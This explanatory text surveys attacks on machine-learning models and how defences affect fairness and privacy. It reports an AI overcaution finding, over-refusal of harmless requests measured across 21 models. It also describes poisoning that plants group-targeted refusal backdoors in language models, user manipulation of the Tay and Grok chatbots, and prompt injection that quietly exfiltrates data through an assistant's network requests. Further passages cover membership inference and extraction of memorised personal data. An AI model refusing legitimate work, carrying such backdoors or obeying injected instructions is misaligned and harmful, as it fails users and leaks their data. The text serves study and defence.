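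An attack can make a model discriminate even if it was trained to be fair. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) tests attacks on models trained under a fairness limit. One model, trained on the COMPAS data, had a limit of 0.10 on its equalized odds difference and reached 0.103 on clean data. Poisoning raised the difference to 0.200 and lowered accuracy from 94.9 to 90.6 per cent. The limit failed because training enforced it on the poisoned records, which differed from the records of the real people the model then had to judge.

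Eunice Chan and Hanghang Tong explain in *Adversarial Bias*, published in November 2025, how poisoning can make a model ignore everything except a person's group. Their proof concerns naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each fact about a person as a separate piece of evidence. For each possible decision, it multiplies how common that decision was in the training data by how common each of the person's characteristics was among people who received it. It then picks the decision with the larger product. Dividing the product for approval by the product for refusal gives

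(ratio for the decision itself) × (ratio for group) × (ratio for income) × (ratio for job) × …

and the model approves if the result is above 1. Suppose an applicant's income counts 3 to 1 in favour of approval, her job counts 2 to 1 in favour, and everything else is neutral. The result is 6, and she gets the loan. If tampered records make her group count 50 to 1 against her, the result is 6 ÷ 50, or 0.12, and she does not.

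Chan and Tong prove that enough poisoned records of a certain form will make the group's ratio as extreme as the attacker likes while pulling all the other ratios towards 1. The model's decisions then depend only on group membership, not on income or job, and both fairness measures reach their maximum of 100 points. The proof assumes that the attacker can add unlimited records and that the model receives group membership as an input. The exact result does not apply to a bank that withholds applicants' gender from its model, though other attributes can stand in for gender.

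To test more realistic conditions, they experimented on German credit records, a survey of drug use and COMPAS, using gender to define the groups. They attacked four types of model: naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases. They varied the poisoning budget, the number of records the attacker may add, up to one poisoned record for every clean one. At the largest budget, the equalized odds difference rose by between 16 and 83 points and reached its maximum in four of the twelve combinations of data and model.

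The attack looks less stealthy than the paper suggests. Accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points, and by at least 18 points in eleven of the twelve combinations, so a bank would almost certainly notice. An attacker who can double the training data also has far more power than one who supplies 3 per cent of it.

The same comparison includes a better example of a hidden attack, which uses one of Mehrabi and colleagues' methods. A version tuned to preserve accuracy raised the equalized odds difference by 34 points for logistic regression on COMPAS while lowering accuracy by only 0.3 points. However, it was unreliable and made the decision trees slightly fairer on all three datasets. How much harm an attacker can do without being noticed seems to depend heavily on the type of model, which the attacker may have to guess.

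Attackers can also exploit the training that teaches language models to refuse some requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) poisoned training data so that models refused harmless requests from or about a chosen group. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, a medical chatbot refused 23 per cent of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but hardly any of the same questions from other patients. A CV-screening tool poisoned at the same rate rejected 27 per cent of suitable candidates from one university, but 2 per cent when the researchers changed only the university's name.

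The poisoned language models stayed as helpful as clean ones on a general test and kept their safety scores. These were small, open models. The attack works only if a developer builds on a tampered add-on from a public website, but many developers use add-ons from such sites. A patient who is politely refused has no way of knowing that other patients received an answer.

### When users turn a chatbot against a group

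People can also make a chatbot produce discriminatory output just by talking to it. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter bot that imitated the speech of a young American. Users soon sent it racist and antisemitic messages, sometimes telling it to repeat them, and Tay publicly posted similar statements. Some users had organised on the message board 4chan.

Microsoft had already run a similar bot in China, with about 40 million users by its own count. Tay, by contrast, ran on an open network with an American audience, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised that week and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft briefly put Tay back online by accident a few days later, then withdrew it again.

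The more recent case involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to people who tag it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Users had tagged it under inflammatory posts, including one that appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and had asked it leading questions.

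xAI had recently changed Grok's instructions. One new line told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. By the company's later account, an update late on 7 July had also brought old instructions back into use. These told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about giving offence, so it echoed extremist posts. xAI stopped Grok's written replies on X after about 16 hours and began deleting the posts. It then removed the old instructions, apologised on 12 July and promised to publish the new ones.

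Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users and too easy to manipulate, which is probably true. But people were provoking Grok before 7 July as well, and xAI's update seems to have turned this routine provocation into a successful attack. Tay is closer to a pure attack, although Microsoft chose to let strangers shape what its bot would say.

Neither fairness measure would cover these cases, because nobody had applied for anything. A tester could instead count how often a chatbot produces hostile text about each group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that refuse to write toxic text about some groups but agree to write it about others. The researchers used this unevenness to attack one of the models, which has 70 billion parameters. It refused direct requests for toxic text about socially marginalised groups but could produce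 such text when asked indirectly. Weaker protection for some groups can thus help an attacker get around the protection of others.

### Finding out who is in the training data

Attacks on personal data often exploit the traces a model keeps of its training records. Membership inference is used to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. Models tend to be slightly more confident on records they were trained on than on new ones, so the attacker submits the record and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models. Learning that someone is in a general database may be harmless, but if a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, membership reveals that the person has cancer.

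Most studies have reported one success rate for a whole dataset. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk for each patient. They used seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency-room records. For each one they trained 200 models on random selections of about half the patients, so that roughly half the models had seen any given record. A record's score is the probability that a model trained on it is more confident about it than a model that was not. A score of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess, and 1 means the attacker is always right. If confidence follows a normal distribution, the score is

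Φ( (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²) )

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence among models that saw the record, m₀ and s₀ are the same for models that did not, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every standard deviation is 1, an ordinary patient whose record shifts the mean by 0.1 has a score of 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while an unusual patient whose record shifts it by 3 has a score of 0.98. If one patient in a hundred is unusual in this way, the average score is still 0.53, and a hospital that looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that everyone was safe.

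In real data, Knolle and colleagues found that attack success across whole datasets was close to guessing, but attacks on a small number of patients were near-perfect. The risk also grew with the size of the model. On a set of skin images, no image had a score of 0.95 or more with a small model, while about one in ten did with a large model, which was also much better at diagnosis.

The patients at greatest risk often came from groups with few records in the data. Among the most exposed 1 per cent of emergency-room records, Black patients appeared 31 per cent more often than in the dataset as a whole. Patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance for people with low incomes, appeared 126 per cent more often. Mammograms that suggested cancer were almost thirteen times as common among the most exposed records as in the full set, even though the researchers had trained the models to predict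 only breast density.

This happens because a model can handle a typical chest X-ray by using patterns that thousands of patients share, so any one of those patients makes little difference to it. An unusual X-ray resembles few others, so the model has to fit that image closely to get it right. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that outliers are especially vulnerable even in models that do not overfit. Members of the bank's smaller group are therefore both hard to protect from fairness poisoning and more likely to have records that stand out.

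There is a serious case that people overrate the threat from membership inference. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that it is a real privacy threat only if the attacker is almost certainly right and the data meet strict, often unlikely conditions. For example, if the training data cover only a sample of the population, a person can plausibly deny being in it. Attacks on language models have also had limited success. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, attacked models of up to a billion parameters, and the attacks' overall scores stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

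Much of this objection is sound, because the attacker normally needs to have the person's record already and learns only whether it was in the training data. But after the hospital results, a low overall score is weak reassurance, because an average like this hides the few people at high risk. The review also accepts that merely revealing that someone is in a dataset can violate their privacy when the dataset is sensitive, such as one from an addiction treatment programme. In the emergency-room data, some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

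### Recovering memorised text

Models that generate text can reproduce parts of their training data. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the text that came before contact details on web pages and checked whether each model continued with the correct details. GPT-J, a 2021 model trained on these pages, correctly produced 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers, or about one in six of each.

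The researchers then translated the passages into four other languages, and the models still leaked some of the same details. A Llama model that had leaked 548 social media handles in English leaked 501 when the passages were in Italian. A provider that tests for leaks only in English will therefore underestimate them. Rewording the English passages reduced the leaks of handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third of their earlier number, which suggests that the attacker needs something close to the original text. An attacker with that text may well be able to find the web page too, so the danger is greater where the source was never public or its owner has since deleted it.

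Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing their training data, but these don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, though the researchers did not try to get round their safeguards. Most experiments on other books recovered 10 per cent or less. Companies have since replaced these models, and a famous novel is not personal data, but the result shows that a commercial product can memorise long passages and reproduce them on request.

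Extraction and membership inference expose somewhat different people. Earlier work found that models are more likely to recite text that appeared many times in their training data, so the person most exposed to extraction may be someone whose phone number many websites copied. Membership inference threatens people whose records are unlike everyone else's. A patient with a rare disease could be vulnerable to both if their story spread widely online.

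### Taking data from a running assistant

An assistant that can read someone's messages, files and notes has access to personal data that was not in its training data. *PrivacyBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether such assistants reveal private information in conversation. They leaked it in 16.31 per cent of cases when the questioner asked directly, and almost as often when the questioner steered the conversation towards the private information. An instruction to protect privacy cut the rate for direct questions to 5.43 per cent. However, the software that looks up material for the assistant still fetched private data inappropriately in more than 60 per cent of cases, so privacy depended on the model not repeating it.

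Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the assistant reads, such as a web page. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports that the assistant sent data out in 423 of 480 test runs. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the sensitive data left only through the assistant's network requests, and its written answer looked normal, so a user who read every answer would not have noticed. These attacks expose the assistant's user and anyone who appears in that user's files, such as a relative whose medical news is in an email. Limiting what an injected instruction can do is a matter of what permissions agents have.

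### Detecting damage to fairness

Chan and Tong urge operators to monitor fairness itself, because overall accuracy can hide damage to it. The usual security tools are a poor substitute for this monitoring. In tests by Al Mamun and colleagues, a detector that identified other kinds of poisoning almost perfectly recognised their attack no more than 13 per cent of the time. Discarding the most suspicious-looking half of the training data removed 48 per cent of the poisoned records, about as many as random deletion would have.

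Fairness figures must also come from someone the attacker does not control. The defence in *Fairis* is for banks that train a model together. It gives less influence to banks whose models are less fair, but each bank reports its own fairness score, so a bank could escape the penalty by lying.

Even monitoring results by group can miss an attack that activates only at certain moments. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) describes a hidden trigger that makes a model perform worse for one group but leaves the groups' results about equal on ordinary inputs. Testing before release would not detect the harm, but monitoring live decisions could if the trigger appears often enough to change the group's overall results.

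Attacks are also harder to detect when they affect a small group. Even a bank that may lawfully hold data on its applicants' ethnicity needs enough cases to tell an attack from chance. If the smaller group's normal approval rate is 58 per cent, the rate among 1,000 applicants will typically vary by about 1.6 points through chance, so a fall to 45 per cent is unmistakable. Among 20 applicants the typical variation is about 11 points, so the same fall could easily be due to chance. A branch that sees 20 such applicants a month would have to combine several months of decisions to be confident that the fall was real, and the poisoned model would keep refusing people in the meantime.

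## How defences against attacks can cost fairness and privacy

Because attacks can take months to detect, a bank has reason to protect its model in advance. Three common defences are adversarial training, outlier removal and differential privacy. Each can work as intended and still make the model less fair or more likely to leak personal data.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training protects against evasion, in which someone alters an input so that a finished model misjudges it. A loan applicant might overstate their working hours slightly because that tips the model towards approval. The defence trains the model on the worst alterations the trainer can find:

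minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), taking the maximum over all alterations δ no larger than r

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ and yᵢ are a training record and its correct answer, n is the number of records, and r is the size of the largest alteration in the threat model. Trainers usually approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent. They alter the original record in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and bring it back within r whenever it goes beyond that limit. They then adjust the model to do better on the altered record.

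The formula averages over all records, so the average can look good while some kinds of input stay easy to attack. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) report in *GF-Score* that researchers first documented this in 2021, finding that accuracy under attack could differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes of image. Shah and colleagues scored 22 robust image models. Among the 17 that sort small photographs into ten classes, "cat" was the weakest class in 13, and the more robust models tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. Because the same class was usually the weakest, they suspect that the cause is the data rather than the training method.

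A difference in robustness between image classes such as cats and cars harms nobody by itself. It can harm people when a class is also a group of people, as in a driving system that withstands attacks on most objects but not on pedestrians. The evidence on robustness gaps between groups such as men and women is mixed. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models on 45,222 US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, leaving sex out of the inputs. Their attack could change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

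An ordinary logistic regression gave men the favourable prediction more often than women, by 19.0 points without an attack and 23.9 points under attack. With adversarial training, the gap was 18.5 points without an attack and 19.2 points under attack, so the defence prevented most of the widening but barely reduced the original disparity. With the defence, the equal opportunity gap on unaltered data grew from 12.2 to 17.3 points, although it varied by more than 4 points between runs. An earlier study of the same records, which Rivas co-wrote, also found that adversarial training worsened a measure based on equalized odds.

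The harm to privacy is better established. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025), a position paper, cites a 2019 test in which all six defences against evasion made membership inference more successful than it was against the undefended model. The defended model must get a whole neighbourhood around each training record right, not just the record itself, so each record influences the model more. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that leakage grows with robustness, including for defences that come with a mathematical guarantee. More training data reduces the leakage, so a bank with few records loses the most privacy by using these defences.

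Researchers still disagree about model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs what the training data looked like. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), several recent defences against it work only because they push the model towards non-robust features, patterns that a tiny alteration can disrupt, so the model gains privacy by becoming easier to fool. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models are an exception, leaking far less than their extreme robustness predicts, but argues that the trade-off reappears more widely once attackers adapt their methods.

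### Outlier removal

Poisoned records often look unusual, so a common defence is to score every training record, delete the suspicious ones and retrain the model. In the version in Waheed and colleagues' Amulet library, the score estimates how much each record contributes to the model's predictions on test data.

Suppose the fictional bank has 1,000 training records, 900 from the majority and 100 from a minority. The filter deletes 5 per cent of the majority's records and 20 per cent of the minority's, because it classes a larger share of the minority's records as unusual.

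| | Majority | Minority | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Deleted | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| After the filter | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |
| After a second pass at the same rates | 812 | 64 | 7.3% |

The minority's share of the records falls only from 10 to 8.6 per cent, but the model also has fewer records to learn from. The random error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so losing a fifth of the minority's records raises the error in any estimate about that group by about 12 per cent (√(100/80) = 1.12), against less than 3 per cent for the majority. The real damage is probably greater, because the filter deletes the least typical minority records rather than a random selection, and applicants who resemble the people in those records lose the examples that would have helped the model judge them correctly.

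Duddu and colleagues cite a study in which a larger dataset made the problem worse because the detector flagged more of the minority's records. Accuracy also falls, since some unusual records are informative. In tests by Waheed and colleagues, deleting 10 per cent of the records lowered accuracy from 84.6 to 81.8 per cent on census data and from 83.7 to 75.4 per cent on a set of small photographs.

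Outlier removal can also expose personal data. If a hospital deletes the records its model memorises, the most exposed patients become safe, but the retrained model memorises the records that are now the most unusual, which exposes patients who were previously well hidden. Duddu and colleagues report that this happens whatever the size of the dataset or the model.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) lists ways for a filter to take groups into account, such as adjusting the scores for group membership or training the detector so that its scores do not correlate with it. If the bank deleted the most suspicious 5 per cent of each group, 855 majority and 95 minority records would remain, and the minority's share would stay at 10 per cent. But an attacker could exploit this rule. If 15 of the 20 minority records that the first filter deleted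 were poisoned, the new filter would delete only five minority records and leave at least ten poisoned ones. The group that the rule protects would then have a model trained partly on the attacker's data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of a computation. A training procedure M satisfies it if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

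for every set S of possible models and every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record. The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε at 1, adding one person's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε at 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, so the promise on paper is weak.

The usual way to train such a model is called DP-SGD. At each step, the trainer takes a batch B of records and works out for each one the gradient gᵢ, the change to the parameters that would most help with that record. The trainer then updates the model as follows:

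new θ = θ − λ × [ (1/|B|) Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/|B|) × ξ ]

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, which limits the influence of any one record. The term ξ is random noise, σ sets how much noise is added, and λ is the step size.

Clipping is the main reason that small groups lose more accuracy, as Cresswell explains. A model tends to do worse on a group it has seen little of, so that group's records have long gradients, which help the model catch up in ordinary training. Suppose a batch has 90 majority records with gradients of length 0.8 and 10 minority records with gradients of length 4, and the gradients within each group point the same way. The majority's gradients add up to a length of 72 and the minority's to 40, or 36 per cent of the total. If the clipping limit C is 1, the majority's sum stays the same and the minority's falls to 10, or 12 per cent. The noise is the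 same size for both groups, so it also obscures the minority's weaker signal more easily.

Experiments since 2019 have confirmed that DP-SGD widens accuracy gaps between groups, and that a smaller ε widens them further. Rare classes also receive less effective privacy protection, according to Duddu and colleagues, so a small group can lose more accuracy than others while being less well protected.

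Cresswell illustrates the danger with a fictional bank, SiloBank, that uses AI to decide on credit card applications. One team checks the new model for robustness, another for fairness and a third for privacy. The first two approve it, but the privacy team asks for better protection, so the developers retrain the model with DP-SGD. Everyone is satisfied, and the bank puts the model into use. Months later, a married couple who share their finances apply for the same card and only one of them gets it. An audit finds that the model heavily disadvantages women. The fairness team had not tested the model again after the retraining.

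### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu and colleagues measure the two causes that they suspect behind these side effects. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record i:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

If a model classifies a patient's unusual scan correctly 95 per cent of the time when trained with that scan and 15 per cent of the time when trained without it, the scan's memorisation score is the difference, 0.8, and the model has largely memorised the scan. A typical scan scores near zero.

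A defence changes how much a model overfits or memorises, and many attacks depend on overfitting or memorisation. Duddu and colleagues break these two causes down into factors such as the amount of training data, the size of the model, the number of rare cases and how differently the model behaves on records it was trained on compared with other records. To predict how a defence affects a risk, they look for a factor that links the two. If strengthening the defence moves that factor in the direction that helps the attacker, they expect the risk to rise. Adversarial training, for instance, increases the difference in behaviour between training records and other records, and membership inference relies on that difference.

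They surveyed published results for seven defences and eight risks. For the three defences above, the results were as follows.

| Risk | Adversarial training | Outlier removal | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Falls | Falls | Mostly rises, depending on settings |
| Poisoning | Can still succeed | Falls | Disputed |
| Copying the model by querying it | Rises | Not studied | Not studied |
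| Membership inference | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Reconstructing training records | Rises | Not studied | Falls |
| Inferring a person's hidden attribute, such as race | Not studied | Rises | Falls |
| Inferring overall facts about the training data, such as the share of women | Rises | Not studied | Falls, unless the attacker knows the training settings |
| Discriminatory behaviour | Rises | Rises | Rises |

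Discrimination is the only risk that all three defences raise. Across all seven defences, 14 combinations of a defence and a risk had no published study. Duddu and colleagues predicted the outcome for two of these combinations and tested their predictions on census records.

In the first test, training a model to treat groups alike made it harder to reconstruct people's data from its outputs when the model used ten facts about each person. The attacker's average error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. The model also became much fairer, with the less favoured racial group receiving the good prediction 94 per cent as often as the other group, up from 47 per cent. However, its accuracy fell from 84.4 to 78.0 per cent. With 20 or 30 facts per person, the privacy benefit vanished, as predicted, because reconstruction was already hard without the fairness training.

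In the second test, the attacker used explanations of the model's decisions to try to work out whether women made up 50 or 10 per cent of the training data. These explanations show how much each fact contributed to a decision, and a loan officer might use them to check the model. Guessing would be right half the time, but the attacker was right in up to 81 per cent of cases when the model used 15 facts per person. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones. Explanations added to support oversight can therefore reveal information about the training data.

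Later results support part of the explanation. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* reports that models can expose outliers without overfitting, which suggests that memorisation matters more than overfitting. Waheed and colleagues then used Amulet to fill some of the gaps in the table. Duddu and colleagues had identified two shared factors suggesting that adversarial training makes hidden attributes harder to infer, but they expected a third factor to decide the outcome. In the new tests, adversarial training raised the attacker's success at inferring race by about 2 points on census data, which Waheed and colleagues regard as negligible. On a set of face photographs, success rose from 67 to 72 per cent at one strength of training, but only to 68 per cent at a higher strength.

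Adversarial training made models easier to copy in some cases. On the face photographs, the copy agreed with the original on 88 per cent of inputs after the weakest training and on nearly all inputs after the strongest. But the strongest training also left the original much less accurate, so the attacker obtained a close copy of a poor model. Outlier removal made no real difference to copying. Waheed and colleagues conclude that the size and even the direction of a side effect depend on the data, the model and the settings, so developers have to measure it each time. Duddu and colleagues say that their framework shows correlations, not causes. It is most useful as a guide to which side effects to test for first.

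### Conflicts that developers can reduce

Cresswell examines ten pairs of desirable properties, including fairness with privacy and privacy with robustness. For every pair, he finds documented cases in which improving either property harmed the other. He concludes that developers should rank the properties before they build a system, write automatic tests for each one and rerun all the tests after every change, a process that would have caught SiloBank's mistake.

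He also considers the objections that protective measures lower accuracy and an inaccurate model helps nobody, that some trade-offs may be impossible to remove, and that attending to everything at once may be too much to ask. He replies that a highly accurate model is useless if the law forbids the bank to deploy it, and that he is asking developers to set priorities and manage the risks, not to maximise every property at once.

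Theory supports the second objection. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan cite proofs that a classifier choosing between two outcomes cannot be private, fair and highly accurate at the same time. These proofs rule out a perfect solution but not better compromises, and researchers have found some. Several variants of DP-SGD, for example, change how they clip gradients so that small groups lose less accuracy.

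Rivas and Frank looked for a compromise between robustness and fairness. They kept the objective of adversarial training but added a limit on the gap between groups:

minimise the worst-case loss, subject to (average score of men − average score of women)² ≤ τ

The score is the model's estimated probability of a high income, calculated on altered records during training. If the gap exceeds the limit, the procedure raises the penalty until the gap is within the limit. With τ at 0.015, the average scores may differ by up to about 12 percentage points (√0.015 ≈ 0.122). The table shows the results for a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else, and the gap is the demographic parity gap between men and women.

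| Training method | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, under attack | Gap, no attack | Gap, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points |
| Adversarial with the limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points |

Under attack, the last method was 8.3 points more accurate than ordinary training, and its gap was less than half as large. When nobody attacked, it was 4 points less accurate. Tightening the limit eventually became self-defeating. With τ at 0.005, the logistic regression had almost no gap under attack, but its balanced accuracy was 59.0 per cent, compared with 64.1 per cent for the model with no defence.

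The smaller gap does not show two changes that would matter to the bank's customers. Most of the improvement came from favouring fewer men, which is known as levelling down. Men's rate of favourable predictions fell by 6.4 points, while women's rose by only 1.8. The equal opportunity gap also changed direction. Under attack, the adversarially trained network recognised high-earning men 9.9 points more often than high-earning women, but with the limit it recognised the women 9.8 points more often. Rivas and Frank prove that closing the gap in favourable predictions does not determine the direction of the equal opportunity gap.

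Their evidence comes from one dataset and three runs of each experiment. They did not test a fairness limit without adversarial training, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Their attacker tried only to cause errors. Attacks on fairness harm it more than attacks on accuracy do, so an attacker who set out to widen the gap might have done so, even though theirs did not.

Methods also exist for reducing the gaps between classes of image. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several that give weaker classes more weight in training or larger margins for error, and one that concentrates on the worst-performing class. All of them act during training, so a deployer who buys a finished model cannot use them and can only measure the gaps. Shah and colleagues' scoring method can do this without running any attacks.

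Making a model fairer can also make it easier to attack. To serve a small group better, a fair model tends to memorise more of that group's records, which makes membership inference more effective against them. Its decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal, also moves closer to many training records, so a smaller alteration is enough to change a decision. The minority applicants in the bank example could get fairer decisions but lose some privacy.

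A developer who wants several defences at once also needs to know whether one will cancel another. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan identify two ways this happens. A later defence can overwrite the changes an earlier one made, or it can remove a weakness on which the earlier one relied. Some developers, for example, teach a model secret responses to odd inputs so that they can later prove a stolen copy is theirs. Adversarial training tends to erase those responses. Their method, Def\Con, checks for both problems in four steps:

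1. Ask whether both defences act at the same stage, which may be before, during or after training.
2. If they do, check whether the second changes the whole model or dataset. If so, it will override the first, and they conflict.
3. If they act at different stages, ask whether the first relies on a weakness in the model.
4. If it does, check whether the second removes that weakness. If so, they conflict, and otherwise they can work together.

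The method's score is the average of its accuracy on conflicting combinations and its accuracy on compatible ones. It scored 90 per cent on eight combinations that other researchers had already tested, and 86 per cent on 30 new ones. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible if they act at different stages, scored 40 and 36 per cent. The tests used two sets of small images, one of clothing and one of faces.

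Def\Con predicts only whether each defence will still do its own job. It would predict no conflict for a bank that rebalances its data to help a minority and then trains with DP-SGD, because the two act at different stages and rebalancing does not rely on any weakness. Yet DP-SGD tends to reduce accuracy more for small groups, and the bank would have to test the final model to see how much of the benefit is left. Amulet cannot yet test two defences that both act during training, such as adversarial training and DP-SGD.

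### From small classifiers to language models

Nearly all these results come from models that sort images or table rows into a few categories. Large language models overfit little but can memorise long passages, so the part of the explanation about memorisation should apply to them better than the part about overfitting. Developers also tend to add defences to these models one after another, after the main training, so there are many chances for a later defence to undo an earlier one.

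Direct evidence of these trade-offs is growing. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) extends the survey's approach to language models and examines how defences that target one of safety, fairness and privacy affect the other two. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) measures the effects of applying two defences in sequence. In one test, the researchers trained two Llama models to prefer safe answers and then made them forget private data. The second step cut the privacy risk score from 0.70 to 0.06 on one model and from 0.99 to 0.03 on the other. The safety risk score rose from 0.47 to 0.51 on the first model but fell from 0.53 to 0.41 on the second. In most combinations of defences, the models' scores on a general knowledge test stayed within a few points of the originals, so a general loss of ability does not explain the cases where risk rose.

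Waheed and colleagues tested whether DP-SGD, a privacy defence, also protects a language model against poisoning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether film reviews were positive. They inserted a meaningless trigger word and a false label in some of the 67,349 training records, so that the model would give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the word appeared. With 67 such records, about one in a thousand, the attack worked 99 per cent of the time.

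| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The defence almost completely stopped the small attack but did nothing against the large one. This fits how it works, since limiting each record's influence does little when thousands of records shift the model in the same direction. Under a known bound, an attacker must alter at least (1/ε) × ln t records to make an attack t times more effective. For a hundredfold gain, that is five records when ε is 1 and one when ε is 8. The protection measured against 67 records was therefore far stronger than the theory guarantees, and a bank should not count on it against an attacker who adapts. The stricter setting lowered accuracy by up to 7.6 points and the looser one by no more than 2.

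A second defence, ONION, deletes words that a language model finds out of place. It cut the attack's success rate to about 8 per cent however many records the attacker had poisoned, and lowered accuracy by roughly two points. Waheed and colleagues did not break the losses down by group. A filter that removes surprising words might well remove foreign names or dialect more often than standard English, a side effect similar to that of outlier removal. Results from small classifiers cannot establish how large that effect would be, but they do indicate which groups a developer should check first.

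## Misuse filters and the people they block

Providers of language models also have to guard against misuse by their own users. Someone with an ordinary account may ask for help breaking into a network or making a pathogen more dangerous, and the provider often has little more than the text of the request to judge by. A security engineer or a virologist may send much the same text, so safeguards also block people who mean no harm.

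### The layers

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey of current practice, groups safeguards by where they act. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in use, they can monitor it and control who has access. They also test models before release, which helps them decide how strict the other safeguards should be.

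| Layer | What it judges | What happens to a harmless person it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, which rewards the model for declining harmful requests | One request | The model declines, though rewording may help |
| Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers | One request or answer | A block, or an answer from a weaker model |
| Account bans | The user's behaviour over time | Loss of the account unless an appeal succeeds |
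| Verified access to the strongest abilities | The user's identity and work | The user keeps the restricted version |

### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a harmless request, and harmful compliance is its unsafe answer to a harmful one. The two rates are

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

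A model that refused everything would block 100 per cent of harmful requests and answer none of the legitimate ones. Real models don't necessarily fall on a line between that extreme and a model that answers everything, so providers may be able to make a model safer without making it refuse more legitimate requests.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested this idea on 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using four sets of English prompts. The largest part of their evidence on the trade-off comes from OR-Bench, which has 80,359 harmless prompts that look risky and 655 harmful ones. A larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and a second model from a different developer labelled them again as a check. These are some of the OR-Bench results.

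| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit a trade-off, but Qwen and Airavata do not. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 means no linear relationship. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially no help in predicting how it handles harmful requests.

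That conclusion is too strong, because the near-zero figure depends on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the published OR-Bench results give a correlation of about −0.38, so the models that refused more tended to comply less with harmful requests. With so few models, that tendency could still be due to chance.

Qwen-2.5-7B refused about 640 harmless prompts, while Llama-3-8B refused about 8,900, and Qwen was no more likely to answer the harmful ones. Two larger Qwen models did equally well. This is better evidence than the correlation, because even one such model shows that a low rate of harmful compliance does not require refusing many harmless prompts, at least on this set of prompts.

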